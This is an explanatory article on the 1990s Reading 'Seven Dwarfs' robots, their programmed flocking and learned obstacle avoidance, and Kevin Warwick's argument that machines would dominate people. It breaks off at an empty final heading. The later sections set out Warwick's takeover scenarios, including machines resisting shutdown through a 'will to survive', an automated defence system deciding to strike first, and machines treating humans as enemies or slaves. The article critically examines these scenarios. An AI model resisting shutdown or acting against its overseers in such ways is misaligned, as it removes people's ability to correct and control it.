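# Kevin Warwick's Seven Dwarfs robots and his warning that machines would take over

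## What were the Seven Dwarfs, and who built them?

The Seven Dwarfs were small three-wheeled robots. Engineers in the Department of Cybernetics at the University of Reading, in southern England, built and rebuilt them during the 1990s. The robots drove around a floor without hitting things and followed one another in groups. Some versions used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions become more likely when they score well and less likely when they score badly. Kevin Warwick, the department's professor, showed the robots in lectures and to the press. He also featured them prominently in his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, which warned that machines would come to dominate people.

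Warwick was a control engineer by training. Born in Coventry in 1954, he left school at 16 for a telephone apprenticeship, then took a first degree at Aston University and a doctorate at Imperial College London on self-tuning controllers. A controller is a device that keeps a process on target, such as a furnace at a set temperature. A self-tuning one measures how the process responds and adjusts its own settings, so Warwick was studying machines that change their behaviour in use well before he had any robots. He held posts at Oxford, Newcastle and Warwick universities before moving to Reading. Many people know him better for a later project in which surgeons put electronics into his arm.

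Cybernetics, the department's field, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded it in the 1940s, and it had a strong British branch. In *Chronicle of cybernetics pioneers*, Brooks (2010) traces the beginnings of robotics to a loose group of post-war British researchers who wanted to imitate animal brains and behaviour. The Reading robots belong to that tradition, and their makers talked about insects and flocks far more than about chess or logic.

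### From the robot insect to the communicating Dwarfs

The makers of the first robot in the line called it a "simple robot insect". Richard Mitchell, David Keating and C. Kambhampati presented two papers on it in 1994, one about its learning system and one about a controller built from a neural network (a program made of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells). Mitchell and Keating (1998) later explained in *Neural Network Control of a Simple Mobile Robot* that such robots explored their surroundings using a few simple sensors, and that researchers used them as a test bed for the behaviour of single organisms and groups.

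The body plan hardly changed after that. Two driven wheels at the back moved the robot and steered it by turning at different speeds, and a free-swivelling castor at the front kept it from tipping over. Ten years after the insect, Hutt and Warwick (2004) were still building exhibits on a single basic robot design, which they compare in *Museum robots* to the robots of 1994.

By November 1995 the department had enough variants to survey them. Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995) presented the robots "in their various forms" at a meeting in London, in the paper *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*. By "completely autonomous" they meant that each robot carried its own power and computer, with no cable to an outside supply or computer, and that nobody steered it by radio. The definition doesn't cover whether a robot sets its own goals, though a lay audience might take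 the term to mean that it does.

Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book, describes the generations in rough order. The robots could avoid obstacles, look for a recharging station when they needed one, and improve by learning. Later versions added simple communication, and with it group behaviour, and they improved over successive generations by a process that imitated natural evolution. Andrew notes an "enormous gulf" between these abilities and those of machines that might challenge people, and says that Warwick's book acknowledges it.

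The best-documented generation of Dwarfs is the one that could communicate. Ian Kelly says on *Dr. Ian Kelly*, his page at a later university, that he designed these robots with Keating and others and built them himself. He spent eight years at Reading, first as an undergraduate in cybernetics and computer science and then as a doctoral student, and finished his thesis on the robots in 1997.

Each communicating Dwarf was about 14 cm wide and weighed under 600 g. A single 8 MHz Z80 processor did all the computing, and the experiments used at most half of its capacity. The Z80 dates from 1976 and was used in home computers such as the Sinclair ZX Spectrum. The robots detected obstacles between 30 mm and 1 m away with ultrasonic sonar, which times the echo of a sound pulse too high for people to hear. Infrared links between the robots carried data at 1200 baud, or about 120 characters a second.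 The robots ran for five hours on one charge.

Other Dwarfs had different equipment. *Robot Teachers*, Goldbaum's report in the University at Buffalo's newspaper, describes two of them, "Happy" and "Bashful", which exchanged data across the Atlantic in 1996. Each was about six inches square, with four ultrasonic sensors and a radio link to a desktop computer connected to the internet. The radio carried what one robot had learned to the other, but nobody used it to drive the robots by remote control.

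Several people share the credit for the robots. Mitchell and Keating began the line, and Kelly built the communicating robots. Iain Goodhew, a doctoral student who was in Buffalo for the internet demonstration, co-wrote the 1995 paper and helped to devise the power supply for the museum versions. Ben Hutt wrote up the museum exhibits with Warwick. Excluding the thesis, Kelly lists eight papers on the Reading robots from 1995 to 1998. Keating is an author of all eight, and Warwick is an author of two.

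That count probably understates Warwick's part, because a professor who leads a group also finds its money and sets its direction. Goldbaum says a group led by Warwick made Happy and Bashful, and Andrew describes robots developed under Warwick's "guidance". Kelly names only Keating as a fellow designer, though his "et al." leaves room for others. It is safest to say that Warwick led the group, co-wrote some of the research and presented the robots to the public. Newspapers tended to simplify this, as in a Times Higher Education photograph caption that has Warwick at a conference "accompanied by his thinking dwarf robots".

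### How the robots flocked

Audiences most noticed that the robots moved as a group. Kelly and Keating (1996) explain the sensing behind this in *Flocking by the fusion of sonar and active infrared sensors*. Sonar detected obstacles, while the infrared system carried messages and let each robot work out where the others were relative to itself. The control program combined the sonar and infrared readings in what Kelly and Keating call "a simple reactive architecture", meaning that current readings led more or less directly to a movement, without a map or planning.

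This way of building a robot owes a great deal to Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later wrote about the British pioneers. In 1986 Brooks published the subsumption architecture, in which a programmer stacks simple behaviours in layers that run side by side and can override one another. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) recounts that Brooks wanted to do without an internal model of the world and rely on layers of reactive behaviour that worked independently. Hutt and Warwick explain that the practical attraction is being able to add behaviours one at a time. The programmer first writes a layer that stops the robot or turns it away when something is too near. A second layer can then steer towards a target and needs no code for obstacles, because the first already deals with them.

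The flocking program had four such layers. The first, which overrode the others, turned a robot away when its sonar detected anything very close, whether a wall or another Dwarf. The second made a robot wander as a leader when it could detect no others. The third kept a robot in its place once it was in a flock. The fourth made a robot speed up and head towards others it detected at a distance. The robots therefore used infrared to move together and sonar to keep apart, and ended up spaced at roughly the distance where the two effects balanced.

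The best-known rules for artificial flocks are those the programmer Craig Reynolds wrote for his simulated birds, or "boids". FutureLearn's *Flocking in Nature and Machines* lists three: steer away from crowding neighbours, towards their average position, and towards their average heading. The Dwarfs could follow the first two with their sonar and infrared. The third is harder for a real robot, because a neighbour's position does not show which way it is pointing. Without some substitute for the third rule, attraction and repulsion tend to produce a clump that goes nowhere.

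A leader solves that problem by giving the other robots something to follow, but a leader fixed in advance can get trapped. When it reaches a wall, its avoidance layer turns it round to face its followers, which are still closing in. It can't get out without pushing through them, and it treats each one it approaches as another obstacle. If it breaks down, the whole flock is stuck too. The Reading program therefore chose leaders dynamically. A robot at the front with nothing to follow could take over, and one that had to turn back into the flock gave up the lead. The group could then turn away from a wall behind whichever robot was best placed.

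The robots did not learn to flock. Kelly and Keating write that the robots "have been programmed to flock", and the rules were complete before anyone switched the robots on. Hu, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Coordination of multiple mobile robots via communication*, likewise present flocking and learning from shared experience as two separate demonstrations. Warwick's argument relied on the idea that the robots went beyond their programming. The flocking is not evidence for this, whatever the learning experiments may show.

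Tech Monitor, citing a *Daily Telegraph* report of a talk by Warwick, describes seven robots like "desktop tricycles for mice" that charged about at random, ran away from anyone who approached, and could travel in file like ducks. Warwick said each had its own character and some were "pretty obnoxious". Simple rules are enough to produce most of this behaviour. A robot that turns away from any close echo will retreat from a person's shoe, which looks like fear to the person. Small differences between motors, wheels and sensors would make supposedly identical robots behave a little differently, and people readily take this for temperament.

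Some of the publicity further blurred the line between programmed and learned behaviour. In 1997 the Ars Electronica Center, a museum of technology and art in Linz, Austria, exhibited a group of the robots. *Learning Robots* (Kelly, 1997), the museum's page on them, says that since their arrival they had come to show herd behaviour and organise group hunts, and were learning to avoid obstacles. Going by the previous year's paper, programmers had supplied at least the flocking, but a visitor would naturally conclude that the herding had emerged by itself.

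Still, programming a flock on real hardware was respectable engineering, because physical robots lack the perfect information about one another that simulated birds have. Kelly later returned to the problem with Martinoli. Their 2004 paper, *A scalable, on-board localisation and communication system for indoor multi-robot experiments*, described a newer infrared system that reached 3 m but located a neighbour only to within 40 cm in distance and 45 degrees in direction. A rule such as "stay near the others" has to work despite errors of that size. The paper used flocking with eight robots as its "non-trivial real-world test".

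### Museum exhibits and a magazine kit

Museums wanted the robots too, but batteries were a serious problem. An exhibit may have to run twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and no museum wants a technician swapping robots all day. Power cables tangle when several robots share a floor. Hutt and Warwick report that in the summer of 1996, Keating and Goodhew solved this by powering the robots through the floor. They covered it with conducting strips, separated by thin insulation and connected alternately to the supply and the return. Five spring-loaded contacts, arranged in a cross under each robot, picked up the current, and a backup battery supplied power during any interruptions.

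The contacts had to work wherever the robot stood and whichever way it faced, and that comes down to their spacing. If the gap L between neighbouring contacts is wider than a strip, the outer contacts can overshoot the strips they need to touch. If L is too small, all five can sit on one strip and its insulating edges, and no circuit forms. The second danger is worst when the cross lies at 45 degrees to the strips, which is where the square root of two comes from:

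W ≥ L > √2 (W/2 + E)

Here W is the width of a strip and E is the width of the insulation. The finished floors had steel strips 38 mm wide and insulation 4 mm wide, so L had to be more than about 32.5 mm and no more than 38 mm. The recommended value, 35.26 mm, was close to the middle of that range. The strips were 38 mm wide only because the conductive tape on Keating and Goodhew's prototype was that width.

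Two of the exhibits on this floor were games. Robochase put two robots in an arena three metres square. A visitor drove one with a joystick and chose whether the other should chase it or flee. Beyond a set range, the computer-controlled robot wandered. Within that range, it either turned towards the visitor's robot and went at full speed or turned away and headed for clear space. The visitor's robot also ran the avoidance layer, so nobody could drive it into a wall.

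Robot Pit, at the Science Museum in London, held up to six robots in an arena of 4 by 1.4 metres and offered four modes. In "Herding" the other robots kept as far as they could from the visitor's robot, and in "Flocking" they crowded towards it. In "Simon Says" they copied its movements. In "Follow Me" the program assigned each robot another one to follow, so that a queue formed behind the visitor's. Hutt and Warwick explain that the herding and flocking modes were similar to the Robochase controllers, differing mainly in the distances that triggered flight and pursuit. During tests visitors could not tell which robot they were driving, so the builders put a light display on top of it. A third exhibit, Learning Robot, did use reinforcement learning.

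The last public version of the Seven Dwarfs was Cybot, a descendant that people built at home from parts supplied with a magazine. The publisher Eaglemoss, working with the university, launched the fortnightly *Real Robots* in May 2001. By issue 17, readers had a robot that could follow a line on the floor and sense light and objects. OrionRobots' *Cybot*, a hobbyists' page, lists sonar and infrared communication among its features, both of which Kelly's robots also had. Later issues added a remote control, a docking station for programming, voice commands and a form of football with an infrared ball. The series ran to 96 issues and came out in eight countries. Its final phase added a smaller companion robot called Tom, with scanning sonar and a set of programmed "emotions".

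## How did the robots learn, and what did they learn?

The Dwarfs were programmed to flock, but some of them learned to avoid obstacles. *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1996) describes the method. The program keeps a short list of situations, a short list of movements, and a record of how likely the robot should be to make each movement in each situation. It updates this record as the robot drives around.

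The robots in that paper had three sets of sonar sensors, pointing ahead, to the front left and to the front right. Each reading was an 8-bit number with 256 possible values, so the three together had 2^24 possible combinations, or about 16.8 million. A robot can't learn a separate response to each of these. It would have to meet every combination many times over, and a Z80 processor can only address 64 kilobytes of memory directly. The designers therefore reduced the combinations to five situations:

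- no object near the robot
- an obstacle in the distance to the left
- an obstacle in the distance to the right
- an obstacle near the left
- an obstacle near the right

None of the five covers an obstacle straight ahead. Presumably the program assigned such an obstacle to one side or the other.

The choice of movements was just as limited. Each of the two motors could run forwards, run backwards or stop, which gave nine combinations. Running both forwards drove the robot ahead, and running both backwards reversed it. Running them in opposite directions spun it on the spot, running only one swung it around the stationary wheel, and stopping both kept it still.

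Each situation has its own fuzzy automaton, which is a list of the nine actions with a probability attached to each. At the start all nine probabilities are equal, so an untrained robot jerks about at random. It then repeats the same cycle:

1. The robot reads its sonar and works out which of the five situations it is in.
2. It picks an action at random from that situation's list. Kelly and Keating compare this to a weighted roulette wheel, on which the more probable actions take up more of the rim.
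3. It carries out the action for a short time.
4. It reads the sonar again and scores the result.
5. It raises the probability of that action if the score was good and lowers it if the score was bad.

The designers wrote the scoring rules. When the sonar detects nothing in range, going forward counts as good. When something is fairly close, any movement that increases the distance counts as good. Kelly and Keating stress that these rules are general and don't tell the robot which action to take. That is clearly true of the obstacle rule, which doesn't mention motors. A robot with its motor leads swapped could still learn to get away from a wall, using different commands.

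The rule about going forward comes closer to giving the robot the answer. With nothing in range, the robot had no echo by which to measure its progress. Unless it could sense its own movement some other way, the program must have counted the command "both motors forwards" as good in itself, which would have left the robot little to discover in that situation.

### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate a standard rule from the study of learning automata, which are simple devices that choose among actions and adjust the odds according to the results. The Dwarfs' own formula may have differed. The Reading group knew this field, since Mitchell and Keating cite Narendra and Thathachar's 1989 textbook on it. The psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had used similar rules in the 1950s to model how animals learn.

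Suppose the robot takes action i and the result is good. The probabilities then change as follows:

new p(i) = p(i) + a × (1 − p(i))

new p(j) = (1 − a) × p(j), for each of the other eight actions j

Here a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one result changes the probabilities. In one example, a is 0.2 and a robot with a wall close on its left happens to spin right. That action starts with a probability of 1/9, or 0.111, which leaves 0.889 for the other eight. It gains a fifth of that remainder, 0.178, and rises to 0.289. Each of the others falls from 0.111 to 0.089, so the total is still 1.

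A second success in the same situation raises the action's probability to 0.431. After five successes it is 0.709, and after ten it is 0.905. The robot still tries other actions, but less and less often.

A failure has a much smaller effect than a success because it doesn't show which of the other eight actions works. Suppose the program takes away a fifth of the failed action's probability and shares it equally among the other eight. Starting from equal odds, the failed action drops to 0.089 and each of the others rises only to 0.114.

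Kelly's doctoral thesis, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, found that only rewarding a robot gave much better results than only punishing it, and that doing both was clearly better than either alone. Punishment probably helps because, under reward alone, an action that works occasionally is strengthened when it succeeds but not weakened when it fails.

Sonar is noisy, and a stray echo can make a bad action look good. With a learning rate of a = 0.5, one such false success would raise the probability that the robot chooses the bad action in that situation from 0.111 to 0.556. A lower rate reduces this effect, but the robot also learns more slowly from correct results.

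### Learning from another robot's trials

Kelly's thesis was mainly about a way to speed this up, which he called shared experience learning. After each trial, a robot transmits the situation it was in, the action it tried and the reward it received. The other robots then update their probabilities as if they had tried the action themselves. With five situations and nine actions, there are only 45 combinations, so each message can be very short.

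In the 1996 experiment, two robots ran the same learning program, but only one received the other's experiences. Sharing made learning faster and more robust. *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly, Keating and Warwick, 1997) reports the same kind of comparison with the same outcome. Despite the word "mutual" in the title, experience passed in only one direction there too. This design is sensible because the robot that receives nothing serves as a control.

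In later work, the robots shared their experiences in both directions. Kelly and Keating (1998) found in *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots* that two robots sharing experiences learned faster than robots learning individually, and that the learned values were more repeatable. In *Increased learning rates through the sharing of experiences*, Kelly and Keating (1998) tested up to four robots, and both speed and repeatability improved as the number grew. Keating and Kelly (1998), in *Increasing Mobile Robot Learning Rates Through Sharing of Experiences*, also compared groups of two and four with robots that did not share, and again found that sharing worked better. These papers overlap heavily and come from the same few people, so they are better read as one line of evidence than as separate confirmations.

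The result isn't surprising, because four robots carry out roughly four times as many trials per minute as one robot, and when they share what they learn, each benefits from all the trials. Sharing can therefore reduce the time learning takes, even if the group needs as many trials in total as one robot would.

Sharing experiences also helps the robots cope with noise. A stray echo that misleads one robot is unlikely to mislead the others at the same moment, so their experiences help to correct the error. The 1996 paper found that sharing allowed higher learning rates, which noise had ruled out for a robot learning alone.

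Sharing depends on the robots being alike. A message that an action worked in a certain situation is useful only if the receiving robot has the same list of situations and actions and its motors respond in much the same way. The designers gave every robot the same program, so the lists matched. But if one robot had a weak left motor, its results would be slightly wrong for all the others.

### Happy and Bashful

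The best-known demonstration of robots passing on what they had learned took place across the Atlantic. Accounts disagree about the date. Goldbaum says only that it happened "on Friday", but her article is in the issue that the University at Buffalo Reporter (1996) dates to Thursday 21 November, so the Friday was 15 November 1996. A Reuters story confirms this. Blanco-Losada (1996) copied the story into *Re: the robot scenario*, a message to an online mailing list, on Saturday 16 November and said that it had appeared the day before.

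Two sources give other dates for the experiment. The archived press release, University at Buffalo's *Classroom Spans The Globe As Robots Learn A Lesson Via The Internet* (1996), is dated 19 September, which may be a slip for 19 November, the Tuesday after the experiment. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), an October profile of Warwick, puts the experiment "last year", meaning 1998. The November 1996 reports rule that out.

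According to Reuters, Keating had started the research programme six years earlier and came up with the idea of the internet link. The Reading group sent Happy to Buffalo and kept Bashful at home, and Buffalo's electrical and computer engineering department provided the computers there. The group planned to have one robot teach the other how to move around a small enclosure, then swap their roles.

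Goodhew, who was in Buffalo with Happy, told Goldbaum that the robots started with two "rules or instincts": it is good to go forward and to move away from objects. These are the two scoring rules from the 1996 paper. "Instinct" is slightly misleading, because an animal's instinct usually includes an action, such as flinching or running, while the robots had only a standard for judging what they had just done.

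According to *Robohelp*, a short report in the magazine Down To Earth, Bashful trained itself to move around without bumping into anything and then taught Happy. Goldbaum reports that Happy, in Buffalo, stood still while the data arrived from England, began to move erratically a few moments later, and was soon gliding around confidently and avoiding the cardboard wall.

It's not entirely clear how much of this skill came over the internet. If Bashful had sent a finished set of probabilities, Happy should have driven well almost from its first move. Its erratic start suggests that Happy received a partial set and improved on it. Reuters also says the robot's own processors used trial and error at the American end of the experiment. But Down To Earth says Happy later received "programming data" on how to carry out specific tasks.

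A robot learning entirely by itself would also have started erratically and then improved. To show that Bashful's data helped, someone would have had to time Happy with and without the data. The laboratory experiments made that kind of comparison, so they are much better evidence for shared learning than the public demonstration.

During the demonstration, Happy unexpectedly began bumping into the wall, perhaps because the floor was slippery or dust had built up on its wheels. Moments later it slowed down, which Goldbaum presents as the robot adapting to its surroundings. Mohammed Safiuddin, the Buffalo professor involved, compared the robot to a baby that keeps bumping into things while learning to walk.

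The learning program could produce a recovery like this. If driving forwards near a wall starts to score badly, its probability falls and other actions take its place. The slowing is harder to explain, because the 1996 paper's list of actions has no slow speed. The robot may have looked slower because it stopped or turned more often, or the version in Buffalo may have had different actions. Or the wheels may simply have got their grip back. It isn't possible to tell from a single recovery which of these happened.

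When someone switched a robot off, it lost everything it had learned from the other robot. It could not build up experience from one day to the next and had to be taught again after each shutdown.

Warwick told reporters that this was the first time a robot had programmed another robot. Kelly and Keating published a paper the same year on passing experience between two robots by radio, so the main novelty was probably the internet and the distance. Safiuddin said the link needed no "extraordinary hardware or software".

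The 1999 edition of the *Guinness Book of Records* listed the demonstration as the first robot learning experiment over the internet. Warwick laughingly told Salon that he had no idea why the entry was there and thought it came "somewhere between Pamela Anderson and the Spice Girls". Salon gave the year as 1998, possibly because annual record books usually go on sale the autumn before the year on the cover.

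Salon also says that the robot in Buffalo learned to zoom around "in the exact same way" as the one in Reading. That can't be literally true if the robots used fuzzy automata, because two robots choosing at random will take different paths even if their probabilities are identical.

Happy and Bashful more likely used fuzzy automata than neural networks, although the news reports don't name the method. Kelly's papers on shared learning consistently describe fuzzy automata, and the two "instincts" that Goodhew described match the scoring rules in the 1996 paper. Some popular accounts say the robot in Reading had a neural network for a brain. The confusion is understandable because other robots from the department did use neural networks. Mitchell and Keating describe networks that processed the sensor readings and developed the robot's control strategy.

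### Learning to queue in two minutes

Museum visitors could watch a similar process from start to finish in the Learning Robot exhibit, which had six small robots on a powered floor. When a detector picked up an approaching visitor, the robots lit up to attract attention and began to act at random. Hutt and Warwick say the robots learned by trial and error, using "a simple reinforcement learning algorithm", and took about two minutes to learn to follow one another in a line. The exhibit then stopped and reset itself for the next visitor.

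The robots in Robot Pit also formed a queue, but a programmer had written that behaviour. Someone who saw only the finished queues would have had trouble telling which robots had learned to form one. The robots in the learning exhibit were still getting it wrong during the two minutes beforehand.

Those two minutes are good evidence that the robots' behaviour changed through experience, but not that the robots came up with the idea of queuing. The designers had chosen the task, and the robots found a way to do it. Hutt and Warwick write of robots learning "the correct actions" for the task, and a reinforcement learning program needs some score that marks actions as correct.

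### What the designers fixed and what the robots found out

The same division holds for obstacle avoidance. The designers chose the sensors, the five situations and the nine actions. They also decided how long each action lasted, what counted as a good result, how much one result should change the probabilities, and what the robots transmitted to one another. The robot learned 45 probabilities, nine for each situation.

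If a robot eventually settles on one action for each situation, it ends up with one of 9^5, or 59,049, fixed policies. Sixteen bits, the size of two characters of plain text, are enough to specify any of them. A programmer could fill in the five entries by hand in a few minutes. The Reading engineers did much the same when they wrote the avoidance layer for the flocking robots, so the Dwarfs could have avoided walls without learning.

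This was still learning in the ordinary sense. Nobody entered the final probabilities, and an untrained robot was equally likely to choose any of its actions. The designers could have listed all 59,049 policies in advance, but they could not have known which one a particular robot would learn, because that depended on what it met and which actions it happened to try early on.

The two scoring rules don't favour turning away from a wall over backing away from it, since both movements increase the distance. A robot could therefore drive forwards until it was near a wall, reverse, and drive forwards again, scoring well at every step while going back and forth over the same ground. The sonar described in the 1996 paper faced only forwards and to the front sides, so the robot would not detect an obstacle that it was backing into.

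A robot that shuttled back and forth like this would be doing something its designers had not intended, but it would still be using actions they had supplied and following rules they had written. Its program did not let it add a tenth action, split one of the five situations into two, or change what counted as a good result.

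## How did Warwick argue from the robots to machine rule?

Warwick's case for machine rule starts from a question about people: why do they run the planet, when so many animals are stronger or faster? His answer was intelligence, and he expected machines to end up with more of it. Across his articles, talks and interviews, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because they are the most intelligent.
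2. Machines can learn, so their programming does not confine them.
3. Machine intelligence can keep growing, without the limits of the human brain.
4. Machines will therefore become more intelligent than humans.
5. Commercial and military competition will hand machines power, and switching them off will be impractical.
6. Machines will therefore dominate humans.

Most of this appears in a short article by Warwick (1997), *Come in humans, your time is up*. The Times Higher, a weekly paper for British universities, printed it the day after *March of the Machines* came out.

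He supports the claim about human dominance with an odd example. If someone were born with 1,000 times the normal brain power, he writes, other people could drop this superhuman into the Thames one night and sleep soundly afterwards. He wants to show that no biological rival is likely to threaten humanity. But in his example the far more intelligent being loses, because everyone else has the numbers and the physical power. He was more careful when Christopher interviewed him in *Kevin Warwick*, where he put human dominance down to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". This makes the handover of power to machines the most important step in his argument.

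Warwick pointed to several advantages that he thought would put machines ahead of humans. He told Salon that computers already beat the brain at arithmetic, speed, memory and logic, and that machines could sense ultrasound, infrared, X-rays and gamma rays. In the 1997 article he also said that a network can spread intelligent decision-making over a wide area, and in the book he argued that machines can expand almost without limit, even into space. These are real advantages, but computers had several of them in the 1970s without being intelligent in any general sense. To argue that machines would become superior in every respect, Warwick mostly challenged others to explain how the human brain would stay ahead, as he did in Salon. That's a fair question, but the lack of a good answer in 1999 didn't prove that there wasn't one.

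Warwick was more cautious at first. In September 1995 he told the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which presents research to the public, that a new form of life was "possible" and that it would be "crazy to say it can't happen", as Connor reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* (1995). He argued that no theory ruled it out, so society should prepare. By March 1997 he was writing that "before long our reign will come to an end". This later claim needed much more support, because showing that an outcome will happen is much harder than showing that nothing rules it out.

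Warwick's argument is most concrete when it deals with power. He writes that an intelligent network with no physical reach could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade. He then imagines a defence system that answers an attack automatically with missiles or pilotless fighters. An intelligent system might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy has one too, and the side with the more intelligent system would win. A side that switched off its own machines at that point would be very exposed. He also says that nobody can switch off the internet, because it is too big and people depend on it too much. In the book, the economic incentive to automate also discourages people from switching machines off, and machines that modify themselves towards a "will to survive" resist attempts to do so.

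Much of this argument would hold even for quite stupid machines. A country that can't do without its air defences can't switch them off, however simple the software. Dependence explains why people might fail to take power back, but not why a machine would use that power against them. Warwick also told Salon that people would be "crazy and stupid" to give machines that sort of control over events. That suggests people have a choice, although elsewhere he treats the outcome as close to unavoidable.

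Warwick based his prediction of how machines would treat people once in charge on how people treat other animals. In 1995 he said that people aren't "nice and generous" to less intelligent creatures, so they can't rely on robots to be. His later book *QI*, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), makes the same point with the line "The sword of life is intelligence." The 1997 article ends with slavery, human farms and perhaps human pets. Farmers keep cows for milk and meat, but Warwick doesn't explain there what use machines would have for a farm full of people.

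### Where the Dwarfs come in

The Dwarfs support only the claim that machines can learn. Warwick told Salon that the internet experiment, in which one robot passed its training to another, was "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt". The critical point, for him, was that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". He disagreed with computer scientists who, he said, had their heads in the sand and believed that people can always determine what a machine will do.

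Warwick was right in a limited sense, since the Dwarfs did learn their own probabilities. But his argument depends on machines that can learn to exceed human abilities, and the Dwarfs' learning was very limited. Each robot could adjust 45 probabilities but couldn't rewrite the program that adjusted them. Salon nevertheless goes straight from the experiment to future robots that reprogram and rebuild themselves without human help.

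Warwick could also make his case without the robots. In the 1997 article, he mentions neither the robots nor learning. He simply observes that people are making more and more intelligent machines. When Christopher asked what evidence he had for doubters, Warwick recommended his book, said "the logic is fairly simple", and argued from human intelligence to machine intelligence without mentioning the robots. A newspaper article has limited space, and the book does describe the robot demonstrations, as Andrew notes. Still, if the robots had been his main evidence, he would probably have mentioned them when asked directly for evidence.

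The robots helped Warwick answer one objection, that a machine only does what someone has told it to do. Most of his argument did not depend on whether the robots could learn.

The robots also made the argument easier to sell. In its description of the 2004 American paperback of Warwick's *March of the Machines*, the publisher promises robots that "communicate in their own language", teach each other lessons and "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". The last phrase greatly overstates the behaviour of a robot that turns away from close echoes.

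Much later, Warwick gave a version of the argument in which simple robots matter more. A learning machine has different senses from a person, he told Abram (2019), in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, so it can draw quite different conclusions from the same surroundings. He compared it to a child whose decisions its parents can't predict. A fighting machine that has to learn who its friends and enemies are may decide that its owners are enemies. He stressed that the machine needn't be superintelligent, because a fairly simple one that learned something unexpected would be enough. Since this danger doesn't require machines to overtake people, a small learning robot is at least the right sort of evidence for it.

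For years Warwick retold the story of a mishap with Rogerr, a robot that followed a fixed rule. Students at Reading built the waist-high dome on wheels to run a half-marathon by staying two metres behind an infrared transmitter that Warwick wore. The sun also gives off infrared, and the robot headed for it and crashed at the kerb. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, says that Rogerr went the wrong way from the starting whistle, whereas Warwick (2000), in *The race to control the robot*, says that it followed him at first. Either way, Rogerr did what its designers had programmed it to do, in a situation they hadn't thought about. A machine can surprise its makers without learning anything, so surprise alone is poor evidence that a robot has gone beyond its program.

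### The robots in public

Audiences saw the Dwarfs often, but Connor's report of the 1995 talk doesn't mention them. His report appeared on Monday 11 September 1995, which fits the dates of the British Association meeting that its president, the astronomer Martin Rees, announced for 9 to 15 September at Newcastle University. The Dwarfs appear in Tech Monitor's undated summary of a *Daily Telegraph* report, in which Warwick tells a British Association conference that nobody can predict what the seven robots will do next.

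The two reports probably describe the same meeting, but their forecasts differ. Connor reports that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years, while Tech Monitor reports that robots would be as intelligent as people within 15 years and might decide to destroy the human race soon after. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, so someone may have misheard. Warwick may also have given both figures for different levels of ability, or taken the robots to the meeting in more than one year.

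A robot that chooses its actions by weighted chance is unpredictable in the same way as a die. Even a robot with entirely fixed rules becomes hard to predict when its sonar is noisy and six other robots are moving around it. The unpredictability Warwick remarked on is therefore not evidence that the robots had wills of their own, though an audience could easily take it that way.

Warwick also took the Dwarfs to an artificial intelligence conference at the University of East Anglia, probably the 1997 Norwich meeting on neural networks and genetic algorithms. The message in the Times Higher Education photograph caption, that machines "may become more intelligent than man", is milder than the book's.

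In December 2000 he gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, which explain science to young people. London's Screen Archives lists the five lectures as "Anatomy of an Android", "Hypersense", "Remote Robots", "Bionic Body" and "I Robot". According to Times Higher Education, he planned to bring the Seven Dwarfs and a robot cat called Hissing Syd. Windfall Films, which produced the Channel 4 version, asks in its description whether robots are leaving humans behind and who will be best suited to thrive in a technological future.

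The choice of lecturer annoyed some researchers. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) wrote on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society that Warwick had often claimed that people would become the slaves of robots, though he probably wouldn't frighten the children with it. Warwick replied that the lectures were about "exciting kids and people about science", according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility*.

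He later admitted that provocation was part of his method. In The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick*, he says that saying something "a little bit confrontational" is an important way to get people arguing in the pub. That is a reason to be wary of his more colourful details, such as the human farms. But he repeated the central claim for more than 20 years and planned much of his later research around it, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity.

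### A treaty, or a better brain

If the most intelligent beings rule, people can either stop anyone from building superior machines or become more intelligent themselves. Warwick proposed both.

According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (1997), Warwick saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty". The description gives no terms, but the phrase suggests the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The military competition he described would work against such a treaty, because a country that cheated would expect to win. Programs would also be harder for inspectors to find than missiles.

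He put far more work into the other remedy, which he had in mind before the book came out. In 1995 he warned that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". The chip he wore in his arm for nine days in 1998 only identified him to the computer in his building, which opened doors and switched on lights. By the British Association's 1999 festival in Sheffield, *Reports and Surveys* was linking him with a "telepathy chip" meant to carry emotions and movement signals between two people.

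In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to the nerves in Warwick's arm. He told Abram that he then controlled a robot hand in Reading from New York, and that pulses of current let him feel how hard it was gripping. His wife, Irena, had two electrodes put into her nervous system, and when she closed her hand he received a pulse. These experiments in communication were striking, but they did not make anyone more intelligent. By 2019, he said, the direct brain-to-brain link he hoped for had still not happened.

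The remedy of upgrading people with implants also depends on the idea behind Warwick's fear of machines, that the more intelligent rule the less intelligent. He told Scientific American that people who refuse implants would become "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. He also told Salon that linking a person to a computer would alter their "values and judgment". So upgrading might keep machines from ruling alone, but unmodified people would be ruled by people who no longer shared their values.

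His view of machines that stay separate from people did not soften. In 2012 he said he could see only a catastrophe if intelligent machines acted apart from humans (Imanol R.H., *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*). In 2019 he still called human-level AI "very dangerous" in BBVA OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*. He argued that human intelligence would improve slowly, while AI would "shoot ahead" within a few years and might not put up with people making stupid decisions. He still wanted to be a techno-optimist, and he based his hopes on linking human brains with AI. Both 2019 interviews came three years before ChatGPT, and his example of a machine that people treat almost like a person was Amazon's Alexa.

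### How the forecasts turned out

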